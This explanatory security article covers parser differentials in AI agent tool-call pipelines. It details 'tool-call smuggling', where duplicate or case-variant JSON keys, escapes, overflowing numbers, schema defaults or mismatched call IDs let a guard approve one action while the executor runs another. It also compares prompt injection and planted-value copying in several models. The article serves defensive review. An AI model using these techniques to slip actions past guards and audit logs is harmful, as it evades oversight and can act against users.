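# Parser differentials in AI agents: when the model, the harness and the tool server read the same call differently

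## How a tool call travels and who parses it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions, such as looking up a record, writing a file or canceling a booking. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a request to run a named tool with given arguments, and other programs carry out the request. Several of these programs parse the request, which means they turn a string of characters into a data structure that code can use. They usually produce the same structure, but when two of them read the same characters differently, security engineers call the mismatch a *parser differential*. In an agent, this can lead a safety check to approve one action while a different one runs.

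Most tool calls take the form of JSON, a plain-text notation for data made of names and values. A request for the weather in Oslo looks like this:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo"}}
```

The model can write this because the prompt lists a tool called `get_weather`. For each tool, a developer supplies a name, a description and a schema written in *JSON Schema*, a notation for stating which fields and types a JSON document may contain. Here the schema would require an object with a text field called `location`. A schema generally allows whatever it does not mention, so an object with undeclared fields still passes unless the schema's author sets `additionalProperties` to false.

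OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the prompt and the list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs code with the arguments, the application sends the output back, and the model either answers or returns another call.

### The components

That account treats "the application" as one program, which in deployed systems it rarely is.

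The *provider* runs the model and offers it through an API. For models with downloadable weights, an inference server such as the open-source vLLM does the same job on the operator's own machines. The *harness* is the program around the model. It builds the prompt, extracts the tool calls, checks them and returns the results. A *tool server* is a program, often run by a third party, that offers tools to agents and runs them on request. *Gateways* sit between these parts. Some translate between providers' formats, and others route or filter traffic to tool servers.

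Two more terms describe roles that almost any of these programs can fill. The *guard* decides whether a call may run. The *executor* decodes an approved call and carries it out. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026), the November study that named tool-call smuggling, lists the forms a guard can take: a permission check inside an agent framework, a gateway that applies policies, a filter that looks for leaking data, or a person who confirms each call. The executor is usually a separate piece of software, often written in another language and maintained by another team.

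Harnesses commonly connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries when it released the current revision in July. In MCP's design, a *host* application coordinates everything, enforces security policy and consent, and creates one *client* for each server it connects to (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The host and clients both belong to the harness. Servers are meant to be very easy to build, and the host takes on the complicated work. The protocol therefore tends to have one program enforce the policy and another decode the call.

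MCP writes its messages in JSON-RPC, a small request-and-response format that the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) defined. A request has a version marker, a `method`, its `params` and an `id`, and the response repeats the `id` so that the caller can match the two. Names are case-sensitive, a rule that the official Go library for MCP once broke. The two methods that matter here are `tools/list`, which returns a server's tools and their schemas, and `tools/call`, which runs one of them. The Oslo request becomes:

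```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo"}}}
```

### From generated text to effect

The table shows the path of such a request through a stack with every optional part. Some rows don't apply to smaller stacks, and some stacks put the guard earlier or later.

| Component | What it parses | What it writes out |
|---|---|---|
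| Provider or inference server | The model's raw text | A tool call in the provider's API format |
| Gateway on the provider side | That tool call | The same call in another provider's format |
| Client library and harness | The API response, then the arguments inside it | An object in memory, often a fresh JSON copy as well |
| Guard | The call, in whatever form reaches it | A verdict and a log entry |
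| MCP client | Nothing new | A JSON-RPC message, with some fields copied into HTTP headers |
| Gateway on the tool side | The headers, the body or both | The original message or a rewritten one |
| Tool server, as executor | The message, then the arguments | Its own typed structure, and often a command, path or query |
| Shell, file system or database | That command, path or query | The effect |

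The top row covers more variety than a user of a commercial API would guess, because models do not share a format for tool calls. Some write JSON, some wrap the call in XML-like tags, and a growing number write what looks like a line of Python. *Tool Calling*, part of vLLM's documentation, explains that the server's operator uses a command-line flag to choose a parser that suits the model. The server can restrict generation so that the arguments must fit the tool's schema. When the model is free to choose whether to call a tool, though, that restriction applies only if the developer has turned on strict mode for at least one tool. Otherwise the model generates freely, the server extracts the call from raw text, and the arguments may be malformed.

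Providers then hand over the result in two different shapes. Anthropic's API returns an object: in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the call arrives as a block whose `input` the developer's code can use directly. OpenAI's API returns the arguments as JSON inside a string, so the Oslo request arrives as

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Oslo\"}"}
```

and whoever wants the location must parse a second time. The sample programs in OpenAI's guide do this with `JSON.parse` in JavaScript, `json.loads` in Python and `json.Unmarshal` in Go. These look interchangeable. They are not: JavaScript keeps the last copy of a repeated name, while Go's standard decoder also ignores letter case when it matches names to the fields a program has declared. A string has the further property that a component can pass it along untouched, so whatever odd features the text had at the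 start can reach the next parser intact. If the application streams the response, the string also arrives in pieces, and the harness has to join them before it has a complete call to check.

By contrast, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note that a component that parses a call and then writes it out again removes some ambiguities, such as a name that appears twice, because the object in memory can hold only one copy. Others survive, such as a second name that differs from the first only in letter case. Whether a given ambiguity reaches the guard and the executor therefore depends on which components come before them and whether those components rewrite the call, and a reviewer cannot determine this from a list of the products in the stack.

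The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026) places schema validation at the gateway, the tool server or both, depending on the deployment. In its worked example of a bank transfer tool, every call passes through a gateway, the tool server validates the arguments, and the harness repairs calls that fail. The schema requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars, a rule that an older version of the tool stated only in its description. This validation is useful, but it constrains only the object that a parser has already built, not how the parser built it from the bytes. Two parsers can build different objects from the same bytes, and both objects can pass.

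The current MCP revision adds another copy of part of the call. When a message travels over HTTP, the client must also put the method and the tool's name into headers, so that gateways can route and authorize requests without parsing the JSON body. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also lets a tool server mark individual arguments for copying into headers. This makes handling requests faster and simpler, but the tool server still acts on the body. If a gateway authorizes a request based on its headers, that authorization covers the server's action only as long as something ensures that the headers match the body.

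The executor decodes the arguments into its own data structure and runs the tool. Often that means inserting a value into a shell command, a file path or a database query, which the shell, file system or database then parses again under its own rules rather than JSON's. The output returns to the harness, which uses the call's ID to match it to the request and adds it to the model's context. Anthropic runs its *server tools*, such as web search, on its own infrastructure, so the developer can't see most of this path and normally receives the results without handling the execution. A guard in the harness therefore has no call to approve.

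A person can also act as the guard. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that the client show the call's inputs before sending them. The person sees text that one component produced from its own parse of the call. If the executor parses the call differently, even a careful reader could approve something other than what runs.

### When a disagreement becomes a vulnerability

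Parser differentials can occur even when no parser has a bug. The JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends but does not require that the names in an object be unique. If a weather request lists `location` twice, once as Oslo and once as Bergen, a parser can defensibly keep the first value, keep the last, or reject the whole document. Problems arise only when components that handle duplicates differently process the same call, so testing either parser alone won't reveal them.

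Tool-call smuggling takes its name from HTTP request smuggling, a well-known precedent in web security. An HTTP/1.1 request can mark the end of its body either by giving the total length or by sending the body in chunks that each carry their own length. If a request uses both methods, and a front-end proxy follows one while the server behind it follows the other, they place the end of the request at different points. The server then treats bytes that the proxy took for the body of a harmless request as the start of a second request, which the proxy never checked. YesWeHack, a bug bounty company, dates the technique to 2005, credits James Kettle of PortSwigger with reviving it in 2019, and considers it still prevalent. The IETF's *RFC 9112*, the 2022 HTTP/1.1 standard, requires recipients to avoid such attacks when a message's boundaries are ambiguous.

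Most disagreements in an agent stack are harmless. Suppose `get_weather` has an optional `unit` field that defaults to Celsius, and the model leaves it out. A component that fills in defaults now has a different call from one that doesn't, even with no attacker involved. This does no harm because no check depends on the unit. A disagreement is a vulnerability when a decision depends on one reading and an action depends on the other. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz break this down into conditions that must all hold: the field affects the guard's verdict, the guard's parser and the executor's parser resolve it to different values, and the bytes reach both parsers without another component normalizing them first. The guard then approves the call based on one value, and the executor runs it with another.

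Their running example is an airline agent whose user asks to cancel a reservation. The guard applies a sound rule, that customers may cancel only their own bookings. A tampered call carries two reservation numbers under names that differ in letter case. The guard's decoder reads the user's own number, so the guard approves the call, but the executor reads the other number and cancels a stranger's trip. The audit log records the guard's reading, so an investigator would see only an approved cancellation of the user's own booking.

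This definition excludes two related kinds of fault. If the guard and the executor share a parser that has a bug, both misread the call in the same way, so the guard has a chance to refuse it. If one component accepts a call that the other rejects, the request usually fails, which sometimes causes a denial of service, but no unapproved action runs.

### Where an attacker can write

The importance of a parser disagreement depends on who can insert the bytes that trigger it into the call's path. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz distinguish three attacker positions and report results for each separately, because an attack that works from one often fails from another. They assume that the model, the guard and the executor work as designed, and that the attacker knows which software the stack uses.

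An attacker can control content the model reads by writing a web page, a shared document or an API response that a tool returns to the agent. This is the easiest position to obtain but the weakest, because the attacker's bytes reach the tool call's arguments only if the model copies them. The model may instead decode, shorten or rephrase them, or refuse.

An attacker can control a tool's schema by running or compromising a tool server, or by planting an entry in a registry of tools. The schema determines which fields exist and which defaults apply, though the values in a call still come from elsewhere. Anyone who connects to a server can list its tools, so the attacker can also copy a legitimate tool's schema exactly and add one field. An attacker who controls both the schema and content is in a stronger position than one who controls only one of them. The model fills in the added field because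 it is in the schema, and the attacker can plant a note describing what to put there. A guard that still checks against the original schema may pass the call without checking the added field.

*Control of a component on the path.* The attacker controls a gateway, router or proxy between the provider and the agent and can rewrite the bytes of a call. The attacker needs a parser differential only if a guard further along can read and deny an openly malicious call. Some ambiguities disappear when a component parses the call and serializes it again. To exploit those, the attacker must sit after the last component that does this, which considerably narrows the choice of places.

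In prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, the attacker plants instructions in content the model reads, and the model makes a call the user never wanted. The call that runs is the one the model wrote, and a guard with a good policy can still refuse it. In tool-call smuggling, the model's decision may be sound, as it was in the airline example. The attack doesn't need planted instructions, so a filter that searches the prompt for them may find none. A guard can also apply a correct policy correctly and still miss the attack, because it checks a different call from the one that runs.

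An attacker who controls content can use it to inject an instruction or to plant a value for the model to copy into a call, but a model's resistance to one attack doesn't reliably predict its resistance to the other. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave four open-weight models two versions of a document, with 25 trials each. The versions differed in a single line, which held either an instruction to change an argument or a specially encoded value with a traceable tag. Qwen3.8-27B never followed the instruction but copied the tagged value into its next call 19 times. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction every time and never copied the value. The test covered only one document and a handful of small models, and the copied values did no harm because the guard and the executor parsed them the same way. The results still show that obeying text and copying it are separate behaviours, and that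 a test for prompt injection measures only the first.

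## What language-theoretic security says to check in a message format

Two parsers can disagree even when neither has a bug, so a reviewer has to examine the message format as well as the code that reads it. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) approaches this by treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings, and the input-handling code as a machine that decides whether a string belongs to that set. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) drew two design principles from this view in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. First, a format should require as little computing power from its parser as the job allows, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the parser can use that power. Second, when components exchange messages, their security depends on their parsers performing equivalent computations on the same input.

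If *E* encodes a message *M* and *D* decodes it, a problem arises whenever *D*(*E*(*M*)) differs from *M*. Two decoders matter in an agent stack, the guard's and the executor's. They need to return the same result for every byte string that can reach both, including strings that no component following the protocol would send.

### Recognize first, then act

LangSec's main rule, "Full Recognition Before Processing", is that a program should check the whole input against a grammar and reject anything that doesn't conform before any other code touches it. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes the opposite habit, *shotgun parsing*, in which programmers scatter checks through the program's logic and hope that one of them catches each bad input. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on earlier parts of the input.

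Shotgun parsing also makes an agent's tool calls harder to review. Suppose a harness finds the tool's name by searching the raw text, decodes the arguments to check permissions, and leaves the file path for the tool to inspect. No component then has a complete reading of the call, so a reviewer has nothing to compare with the executor's reading. Momot and colleagues would have the harness decode the JSON, validate the result against a complete schema as a separate step, and only then start the application logic.

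Their evidence that this matters comes from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL reported between January 2015 and June 2016 and judged that better input handling would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. They attributed none of the 47 to a format too complex for its parsers to be compared, which is the fault that LangSec's mathematics addresses most directly. These judgments were made in hindsight by advocates of LangSec, and they cover only one library.

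### What theory can prove about two parsers

Formal language theory sorts languages by the machine needed to recognize them. A *regular* language, such as the set of dates written like 2026-12-05, needs only a finite-state machine, whose memory stays the same size however long the input is. A *context-free* language can nest structures to any depth, as JSON does when an object contains another object. Recognizing one takes a pushdown machine, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. It pushes a mark onto the stack for each opening brace and removes one for each closing brace. Context-sensitive languages need a more powerful machine still, and for some languages beyond those, no program can reliably tell valid strings from invalid ones.

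A pushdown machine is *deterministic* if it never has more than one possible move. A nondeterministic machine may have several, and it accepts the input if any series of choices succeeds. Because of this nondeterminism, no algorithm can determine for every pair of context-free grammars whether the two generate the same strings.

The standard proof shows that an algorithm for answering that question would also solve the halting problem. A program's complete run, from start to halt, can be written as one long string of memory snapshots. With a suitable layout, a context-free grammar can generate every string that is *not* a correct record of such a run, because a nondeterministic machine can guess where the mistake is and use its stack to compare the two snapshots there. If the program never halts, no correct record exists, and the grammar generates every string. An algorithm that could compare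 this grammar with the trivial grammar for "every string" would therefore reveal whether the program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs.

The proof doesn't apply to deterministic machines, because they can't guess. Whether equivalence is decidable for them stayed open until 1997, when Géraud Sénizergues showed that it is. If two context-free grammars differ, trying strings in order of length will eventually find one that only one of them generates. If the grammars are equivalent, this search never ends. For deterministic machines, Sénizergues supplied a formal system in which every true equivalence has a finite proof, so searching for a proof and a differing string in parallel always gives an answer.

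Because of this result, Momot and colleagues recommend keeping formats within the deterministic context-free class. They concede that developers can hardly verify real implementations this way. The class is narrower than Sassaman and colleagues suggest when they call every unambiguous grammar deterministic. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a machine reading from left to right can't tell where the middle is without guessing.

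There is a more basic problem, which Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, bring out: two parsers can accept exactly the same strings and still read them differently. Take two grammars for subtraction:

```
Grammar 1:  E → E - 1  |  1
Grammar 2:  E → 1 - E  |  1
```

Two grammars can both generate `1-1-1`, but one groups it as (1-1)-1, which is -1, and the other as 1-(1-1), which is 1. A reviewer wants *structural equivalence*, which means that the grammars generate the same strings with the same parse trees. A 1968 result shows that an algorithm can decide this for all context-free grammars. The method is to add brackets to every rule so that the string shows the parse tree. The two grammars then generate `[[[1]-1]-1]` and `[1-[1-[1]]]`. The comparison is decidable because bracketed grammars are always deterministic.

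All of this applies to grammars, but most production parsers are ordinary code written without one. Ali and Smith found one that used the command-line search tool `grep` to extract a keyword from its input. No general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. The theory helps mainly when developers generate both parsers from one grammar, and sharing a single parser removes the need to check equivalence.

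Security monitors have the same difficulty. Sassaman and colleagues argue that an intrusion detection system has to match the input processing of the program it protects, and that adding one to a vulnerable program swaps one intractable problem for another. They reject the whole approach, which goes too far for an agent's guard because, no matter how good the parsers are, someone has to decide whether a call is permitted. But their objection holds against a guard that decodes the call for itself.

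### Certificates with several names

Parser differentials became established as a security subject through a case involving the certificates behind secure websites. A site's owner asks a certificate authority to link an encryption key to a name. The name has many parts, such as a country and an organization, but browsers use only the *Common Name*, which holds the site's domain. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by emailing the domain's registered contacts, and then signs a certificate. A visitor's browser verifies the signature and compares the Common Name with the site's address.

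The format allows a certificate to contain several Common Names. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) found that the software of the time handled these in incompatible ways. OpenSSL's most convenient function returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted a certificate if any of its names matched. Firefox used only the last name and allowed it to be a bare wildcard.

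An attacker who owned an obscure domain could therefore list it first and add other names after it. A certificate authority that read only the first name would email the attacker, get consent and sign the certificate. Internet Explorer would trust it for a bank listed further down. If the last name was a wildcard, Firefox would trust the certificate for every site on the web.

The paper demonstrates how the browsers behaved but only infers what the authorities did. It reports finding the first-name-only function in six open-source programs and, outside OpenSSL's documentation, no program that used it to go through the whole list. It reasons from this that authorities with OpenSSL-based software might well make the same mistake.

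Attackers had other routes besides repeated names. A numeric code marks a field as a Common Name, and Internet Explorer also recognized the code when it had extra leading zeros or was so large that it overflowed and wrapped around to the right value. OpenSSL treated such a field as unknown, and authorities had to let unknown fields through. Another variant put a null byte in the middle of a name. An authority could read past the null to the attacker's domain at the end, while browsers stopped at the null and read only the bank's domain. The certificate protocols were supposed to use a strict encoding, but real parsers accepted a much looser one.

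In agent terms, the authority was the guard and the browser was the executor. The signature proved that the browser had received exactly the bytes the authority had approved, but it did not stop the attack. No one could simply fix the faulty parser, either. Kaminsky and colleagues thought Internet Explorer's policy on multiple names was probably correct, and they said responsibility for repairs was spread across browser makers, library maintainers and certificate authorities.

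### Root causes in other formats

Ali and Smith sorted 18 published examples into eight root causes. The right-hand column of the table applies each cause to an agent stack.

| Root cause | Published example | Where to look in an agent stack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | Android's package verifier read a length as a signed number and its extractor read it as unsigned, so they found the data in different places | Numbers that a component converts to a fixed-size type |
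| Ambiguous delimiter | A web shop's file check read past a null byte, and the call that opened the file stopped there | Strings that pass from JSON to a shell or file system |
| Higher-order differential, where one format carries another | Zoom's server saw one XML message and the recipient's client saw two, because they decoded an invalid character differently | The text encoding underneath the JSON |
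| Different canonical forms | In an F5 product, a proxy and the server behind it cleaned up the same URL differently | Paths and URLs that both guard and executor normalize |
| Ignored semantics | GitLab's proxy ignored a header that changes a request's HTTP method, and the server obeyed it | Headers or options that only one component supports |
| Ambiguous semantics | An Android package held two files with one name; the system verified one and installed the other | Repeated argument names |
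| Human reader | A PDF reader's warning included the name of an attached file, which the attacker had worded to look like part of the warning | Dialogs in which a person confirms a call |
| Ambiguous specification | Email software disagrees about underscores in host names, which fall under three separate standards | Rules split between a schema, a description and a server's code |

The survey includes only bugs whose cause could be established with confidence from public information, and it limits the number in each category. It is not meant to be complete, and one bug can have several causes. It is therefore useful as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't show which cause is most common.

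The examples also led Ali and Smith to criticize their starting model, in which both parsers accept a valid input but build different trees. In the Zoom case, the input was invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. In the GitLab case, the proxy and the server could build identical trees and still disagree about what the header meant, so a tool that compared trees would have missed the disagreement. Ali and Smith suggest attribute grammars, which attach rules about values and meaning to the rules about form.

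### A checklist for agent formats

The LangSec papers suggest five questions for any format that carries a tool call:

1. Does a written grammar settle whether any given string is valid?
2. Can a parser check the entire input with no more memory than a single stack?
3. Does every valid input have one meaning, even when a field is missing or repeated?
4. Does each field have one purpose, with no special values that change what it means?
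5. Does any field contain text in another language, such as a shell command?

JSON does well on the first two questions. It has a short grammar, and the first character of each value shows whether an object, array, string, number or keyword follows, so a deterministic pushdown machine can parse it. It fails the third because the standard only recommends unique names. Ali and Smith add that the standard gives no order of precedence for repeated names and requires parsers to accept every conforming text. The grammar also puts no limit on the length of a number, although most programs store numbers in a fixed amount of space.

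Momot and colleagues count JSON among the formats that can stay deterministic context-free if they avoid complex inner dependencies. A rule against repeated names is such a dependency, so a grammar that enforced it would no longer be context-free.

The proof uses the pumping lemma for context-free languages. Any sufficiently long string in such a language contains one or two pieces that can be deleted together, or repeated together any number of times, and the result is still in the language. The proof applies this to an object whose names are the empty string, `a`, `aa`, `aaa` and so on up to a great length, each with the value 0. If the pieces lie inside names, deleting them shortens one or two names, and at least one of them then duplicates another name, because the object already has a name of every shorter length. If a piece includes a comma, writing it three times in a row produces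 the same member twice. Any other choice breaks JSON's syntax. No choice of pieces works, so no context-free grammar generates exactly the objects with unique names.

Duplicates are still easy to detect, because a parser only has to store the names it has seen in each object. But the rule can't be part of the context-free grammar from which developers generate parsers, so they have to enforce it in additional code, which some components may lack. If a schema lists every permitted field, the checker needs only one bit of memory per field. It still has to run on the original text, before a decoder discards the duplicates.

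JSON Schema applies only to data that a parser has already decoded, but much of it is simple to check. The approval-code rule in the bank transfer example requires a validator to store one fact about the amount. The `uniqueItems` keyword, which forbids repeated entries in an array, is harder to check because it takes a message format out of the context-free class, as unique names do. The 2020-12 version of JSON Schema makes enforcing the `format` keyword optional, so two conforming validators can disagree about whether "yesterday" is an acceptable date.

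Special values can give a field a second function. Momot and colleagues recommend adding another field for that function. They cite a flaw in NTP, the protocol that synchronizes computers' clocks, where the field that selected a cryptographic key could also signal that no authentication was necessary. A tool has the same weakness if its `account` field normally holds an account number but also accepts `all` to mean every account.

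A tool's plain-language description fails the first question because no grammar determines what conforms to it. The model reads the description, but an ordinary policy engine can't enforce it. Any rule that a permission decision depends on belongs in the schema or the guard's policy, even if the description repeats it for the model.

An argument called `command` passes validation if it is a string, but the shell interprets that string as code in a programming language. No algorithm can identify every malicious input in a language that powerful. Sassaman and colleagues describe a way to restrict what such a field accepts, using a 2005 tool for database queries called Dejector. Given a set of known good queries, Dejector removes every rule they don't use from the database's own grammar and generates a recognizer for the remaining rules. Competing tools used a different SQL grammar without proof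 that it matched the database's. Dejector avoids that mismatch, but its operator has to keep it matched to the exact version of the database's parser.

### Where the theory stops

A language model turns text into a structured call, but unlike a parser, which accepts a defined set of inputs and rejects the rest, it produces some continuation for almost any text and may produce a different one on the next run. The main difficulty in comparing two models is that no specification defines the one correct call for a given conversation, so the claim that they read a prompt equivalently has no precise meaning. Undecidability is not the obstacle, because a limited context window allows only a finite number of inputs, which could in principle be compared exhaustively, though there are far too many in practice. LangSec becomes useful when the harness receives the model's output and can treat it as untrusted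 input with a grammar.

Even there, it doesn't cover some security faults. Momot and colleagues put 12 of the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities in this group, mostly errors in cryptography or in handling simultaneous operations. They also classify SQL injection as a failure to validate input, which doesn't fit every case. The surname O'Brien is valid under any sensible grammar for names, but its apostrophe can end a quoted string early if a program pastes it into a database query. The fault in that case is in how the program writes the query.

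Checking a call against a grammar also doesn't establish whether the call should be made. A call that results from prompt injection may be well-formed, and every component may parse it the same way, so the guard's policy has to stop it.

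## Checking how the guard and the executor read the arguments

A guard usually tests values that a parser produces from a tool call's text. The parser decodes the characters, assembles names and values into an object, gives each value a type and often passes the object to a schema validator. When one response contains several calls, a component must also track which result belongs to which call. JSON or JSON Schema leaves a choice open at each step, so a reviewer has to find out how the guard's software and the executor's software each handle it. This behavior is often documented, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built a test harness for cases where it isn't.

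### Escapes and raw-text filters

In a JSON string, a writer may replace any character with a numeric escape, which is a backslash, the letter `u` and four hexadecimal digits. A parser converts the escape back, so the plain and escaped spellings give the same string. In the standard *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), Bray (2017) warns that software may treat equal strings as different if it compares them without converting escapes.

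The guard's parser and the executor's parser seldom disagree about the arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that every pair of parsers they tested agreed, although they used only three inputs. The problem arises when the guard doesn't parse the call, as with a data-loss filter that searches the raw text for forbidden words. If one letter of a forbidden word is escaped, the filter misses the word, but the executor's parser decodes the letter and restores the word.

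Stray half-characters are a rarer problem. JSON escapes any character outside Unicode's first 65,536 as a pair of codes, and its grammar lets half of a pair appear alone. Bray says software that receives such a string behaves unpredictably. *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a 2021 survey of 49 parsers by the security company Bishop Fox, found two that dropped the stray half without an error. In its demonstration, a user created a role with the name of a built-in administrator role plus a stray half at the end. The services that checked and stored the role treated it as new, but the administration service dropped the half and let the user in. The attack required a database that stored invalid text without an error, which Bishop Fox considered the harder condition to meet.

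### Repeated names

Bray describes parsers that keep one copy of a repeated name, others that reject the document, and some that return every copy. RFC 8259 only recommends unique names, and ECMA-404, a parallel standard with the same grammar, has no such recommendation. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records a request to resolve that difference, which the IETF rejected a day later. Reviewers should expect the standards to keep leaving the handling of repeated names to each parser.

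A parser differential in the database CouchDB, disclosed in 2017, let ordinary users create administrators. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), the database's Erlang and JavaScript JSON parsers handled a repeated `roles` field in user records differently. Rapid7 reports that CouchDB used the second copy to decide whether to allow the write and the first to determine what the new user could do afterwards. Combined with another flaw, this also let attackers run shell commands on the server. The maintainers told users to upgrade to version 1.7.1 or 2.1.1. Both parsers were part of one product, so getting the guard and the executor from the same vendor doesn't ensure that they agree.

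Seven of the 49 parsers in Bishop Fox's survey kept the first copy of a repeated key. None was the most common parser for its language, but some were popular for their speed. Bishop Fox built a small online shop to show the effect. Its cart service used Python's standard parser, which keeps the last copy. The service checked the order against a JSON Schema, then forwarded the original text to a payment service that used a Go library that keeps the first copy. An order that gave one item's quantity twice, the first time as a negative number, passed the check. The shop would have shipped goods worth $700 and charged $300.

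The cart service could have written the order out from its parsed object. That normally removes the duplicate key, but Bishop Fox found exceptions. The C++ library RapidJSON gave the program one value but wrote both back out. The Java library json-iterator gave the program the first value but wrote out the last. These results are for versions from 2020 and earlier, so a reviewer who relies on a component to remove duplicates should test the version in use.

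### Letter case

Go's original JSON package treats `location` and `Location` as the same field. Trail of Bits, a software auditing company, called this the package's most critical pitfall in *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (June 2025), because the default parsers for JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java don't do it. Go's documentation said the package would prefer an exact match, but in practice it used the last match, even when an earlier one was exact. It also matched two non-ASCII characters to the letters *s* and *k*, so a search for upper- and lower-case variants would miss some spellings.

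Trail of Bits had found authentication bypasses of this kind in client systems. In the pattern it describes, an authorization service reads a permitted action from a request, but a proxy written in Go reads a forbidden action from the same text and forwards the request based on that reading. At the time, the Go package's only option for stricter parsing was to reject unknown fields. Trail of Bits wrote a workaround that parsed the input twice, but it still missed names repeated with the same spelling.

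Go's newer package, `encoding/json/v2`, has stricter defaults. It returns an error for duplicate names, according to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, and matches names case-sensitively, according to Go's *Package json*. The Go Blog gave security as a reason for rejecting duplicates, citing the CouchDB flaw. The new package still ignores unknown fields unless the developer configures it to reject them.

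The old package remains in use with its old rules, although a blog post, *encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go’s Default*, reports that it now runs on the new package's code. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the old package from Go 1.27.4, and it still ignored letter case. A reviewer therefore has to check which package each component imports and with which options, even if Go is up to date.

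### Numbers and types

The JSON standard (Bray) lets implementations limit the range and precision of numbers. It treats only integers from −(2⁵³ − 1) to 2⁵³ − 1 as safe, because many programs store every number in 64-bit floating-point format. Outside that range, rounding can turn neighboring integers into the same number, as when 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. A tool that uses long integers as account numbers could therefore act on the wrong account. Writing identifiers as strings avoids this.

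Bishop Fox gave parsers an integer made of 96 nines. Some kept it exactly, some rounded it, one returned the largest 64-bit integer, and one returned zero. The payment service in the demonstration used the parser that returned zero, so an order for that many gift cards cost nothing. The parser's library offered a way to detect the overflow, but the demonstration code didn't use it.

If an argument should be a number but arrives as the string `"12"`, one component may convert it and another reject it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found this difference between two of MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which they left unnamed while their reports to maintainers were open. One SDK converted the string and accepted integers above 2⁵³, and the other rejected both. Python's standard parser accepts NaN ("not a number") by default and reads an oversized number as infinity. The JSON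 standard (Bray) forbids both values in JSON but allows parsers to accept extensions, so this behavior is permitted.

### What a schema leaves open

A schema can't resolve a repeated name, because validation starts only after parsing. *JSON Schema* version 2020-12 (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) leaves the behavior undefined because its data model has no object with two identical names. The specification also treats numbers as decimals of unlimited precision and warns that some parsers can't hold them. A validator can therefore correctly approve a number that the parser has already changed.

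*Default values.* A schema can declare a default for an optional field. JSON Schema's *Annotations* explains that validators do not use the default to fill in a missing value. The default typically signals that omitting the field means the same as supplying that value. Some software fills it in anyway. *Modifying data during validation*, from the documentation of the JavaScript validator Ajv, describes options that insert defaults, convert types and delete undeclared fields. It warns that these options are non-standard and that results can depend on the order in which the validator applies a schema's rules. In one of its examples, an object that fits the second of two permitted forms fails because the validator deleted the object's only field while testing the first. Another setting replaces an empty string or a null with the default, which could override a value the model wrote deliberately.

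These options change the object that the program passes in. If a guard validates a copy and then forwards the original, it checks values that the executor never receives. The same problem arises if the default in a tool's code differs from the schema's.

*Undeclared fields.* The handlers in the official MCP SDKs drop a field that the schema doesn't list. But Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz read the source code of gateways and found that these forward such a field when they translate a call between providers' formats.

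Setting `additionalProperties` to false rejects undeclared fields in only one object, so each nested object needs its own setting. The keyword also covers only the fields declared alongside it. If a schema combines several parts with `allOf`, setting it to false in one part rejects the fields declared in the others. JSON Schema 2019-09 and later versions offer `unevaluatedProperties`, which takes the other parts into account.

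*Schema versions.* In older versions of JSON Schema, the keyword `items` could hold a list of schemas, one for each position in an array. In 2020-12, `prefixItems` holds that list and `items` must hold a single schema. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave a schema with the old list form to validators for both versions. The older validators accepted the schema and rejected the test arguments, while the newer ones rejected the schema itself. A mismatch can be harder to notice when an older validator reads a newer schema. Wright and colleagues advise implementations to treat a keyword they don't support as an annotation, so an older validator may skip a rule that uses a newer keyword.

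A schema can specify which version of JSON Schema it uses, and Model Context Protocol has adopted 2020-12 as the default for tool schemas that don't. But Ajv's *JSON Schema* lists draft-07 as the default version and marks 2020-12 as a breaking change. A guard that uses Ajv without selecting a version therefore applies the wrong rules to most MCP tools. JSON Schema also isn't a formal internet standard yet, and IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) is a draft from May.

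### Matching calls and results by ID

A model's response can contain several tool calls, each with an ID that links it to its result. Components can parse every argument identically and still match the same ID or list position to different calls.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this with a response that asked to read one file and delete another. The guard approved calls by their position in the list, so it allowed the read and denied the deletion. The executor looked up each piece of work by ID, using one of three rules: take the first match, take the last match, or take the first match but use position if there is none. They ran the original response and five altered versions under each rule, for 18 runs in all. Each altered version had a repeated, swapped or missing ID, a result for an unknown call, or results in reverse order.

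The denied deletion ran in 10 of the 18 cases. Swapped, missing and reordered IDs caused this under all three rules, while a repeated ID caused it only when the last match was used. In four of the five altered versions, a component that matched results by position also gave the model one call's result as if it belonged to the other.

### How often components disagree

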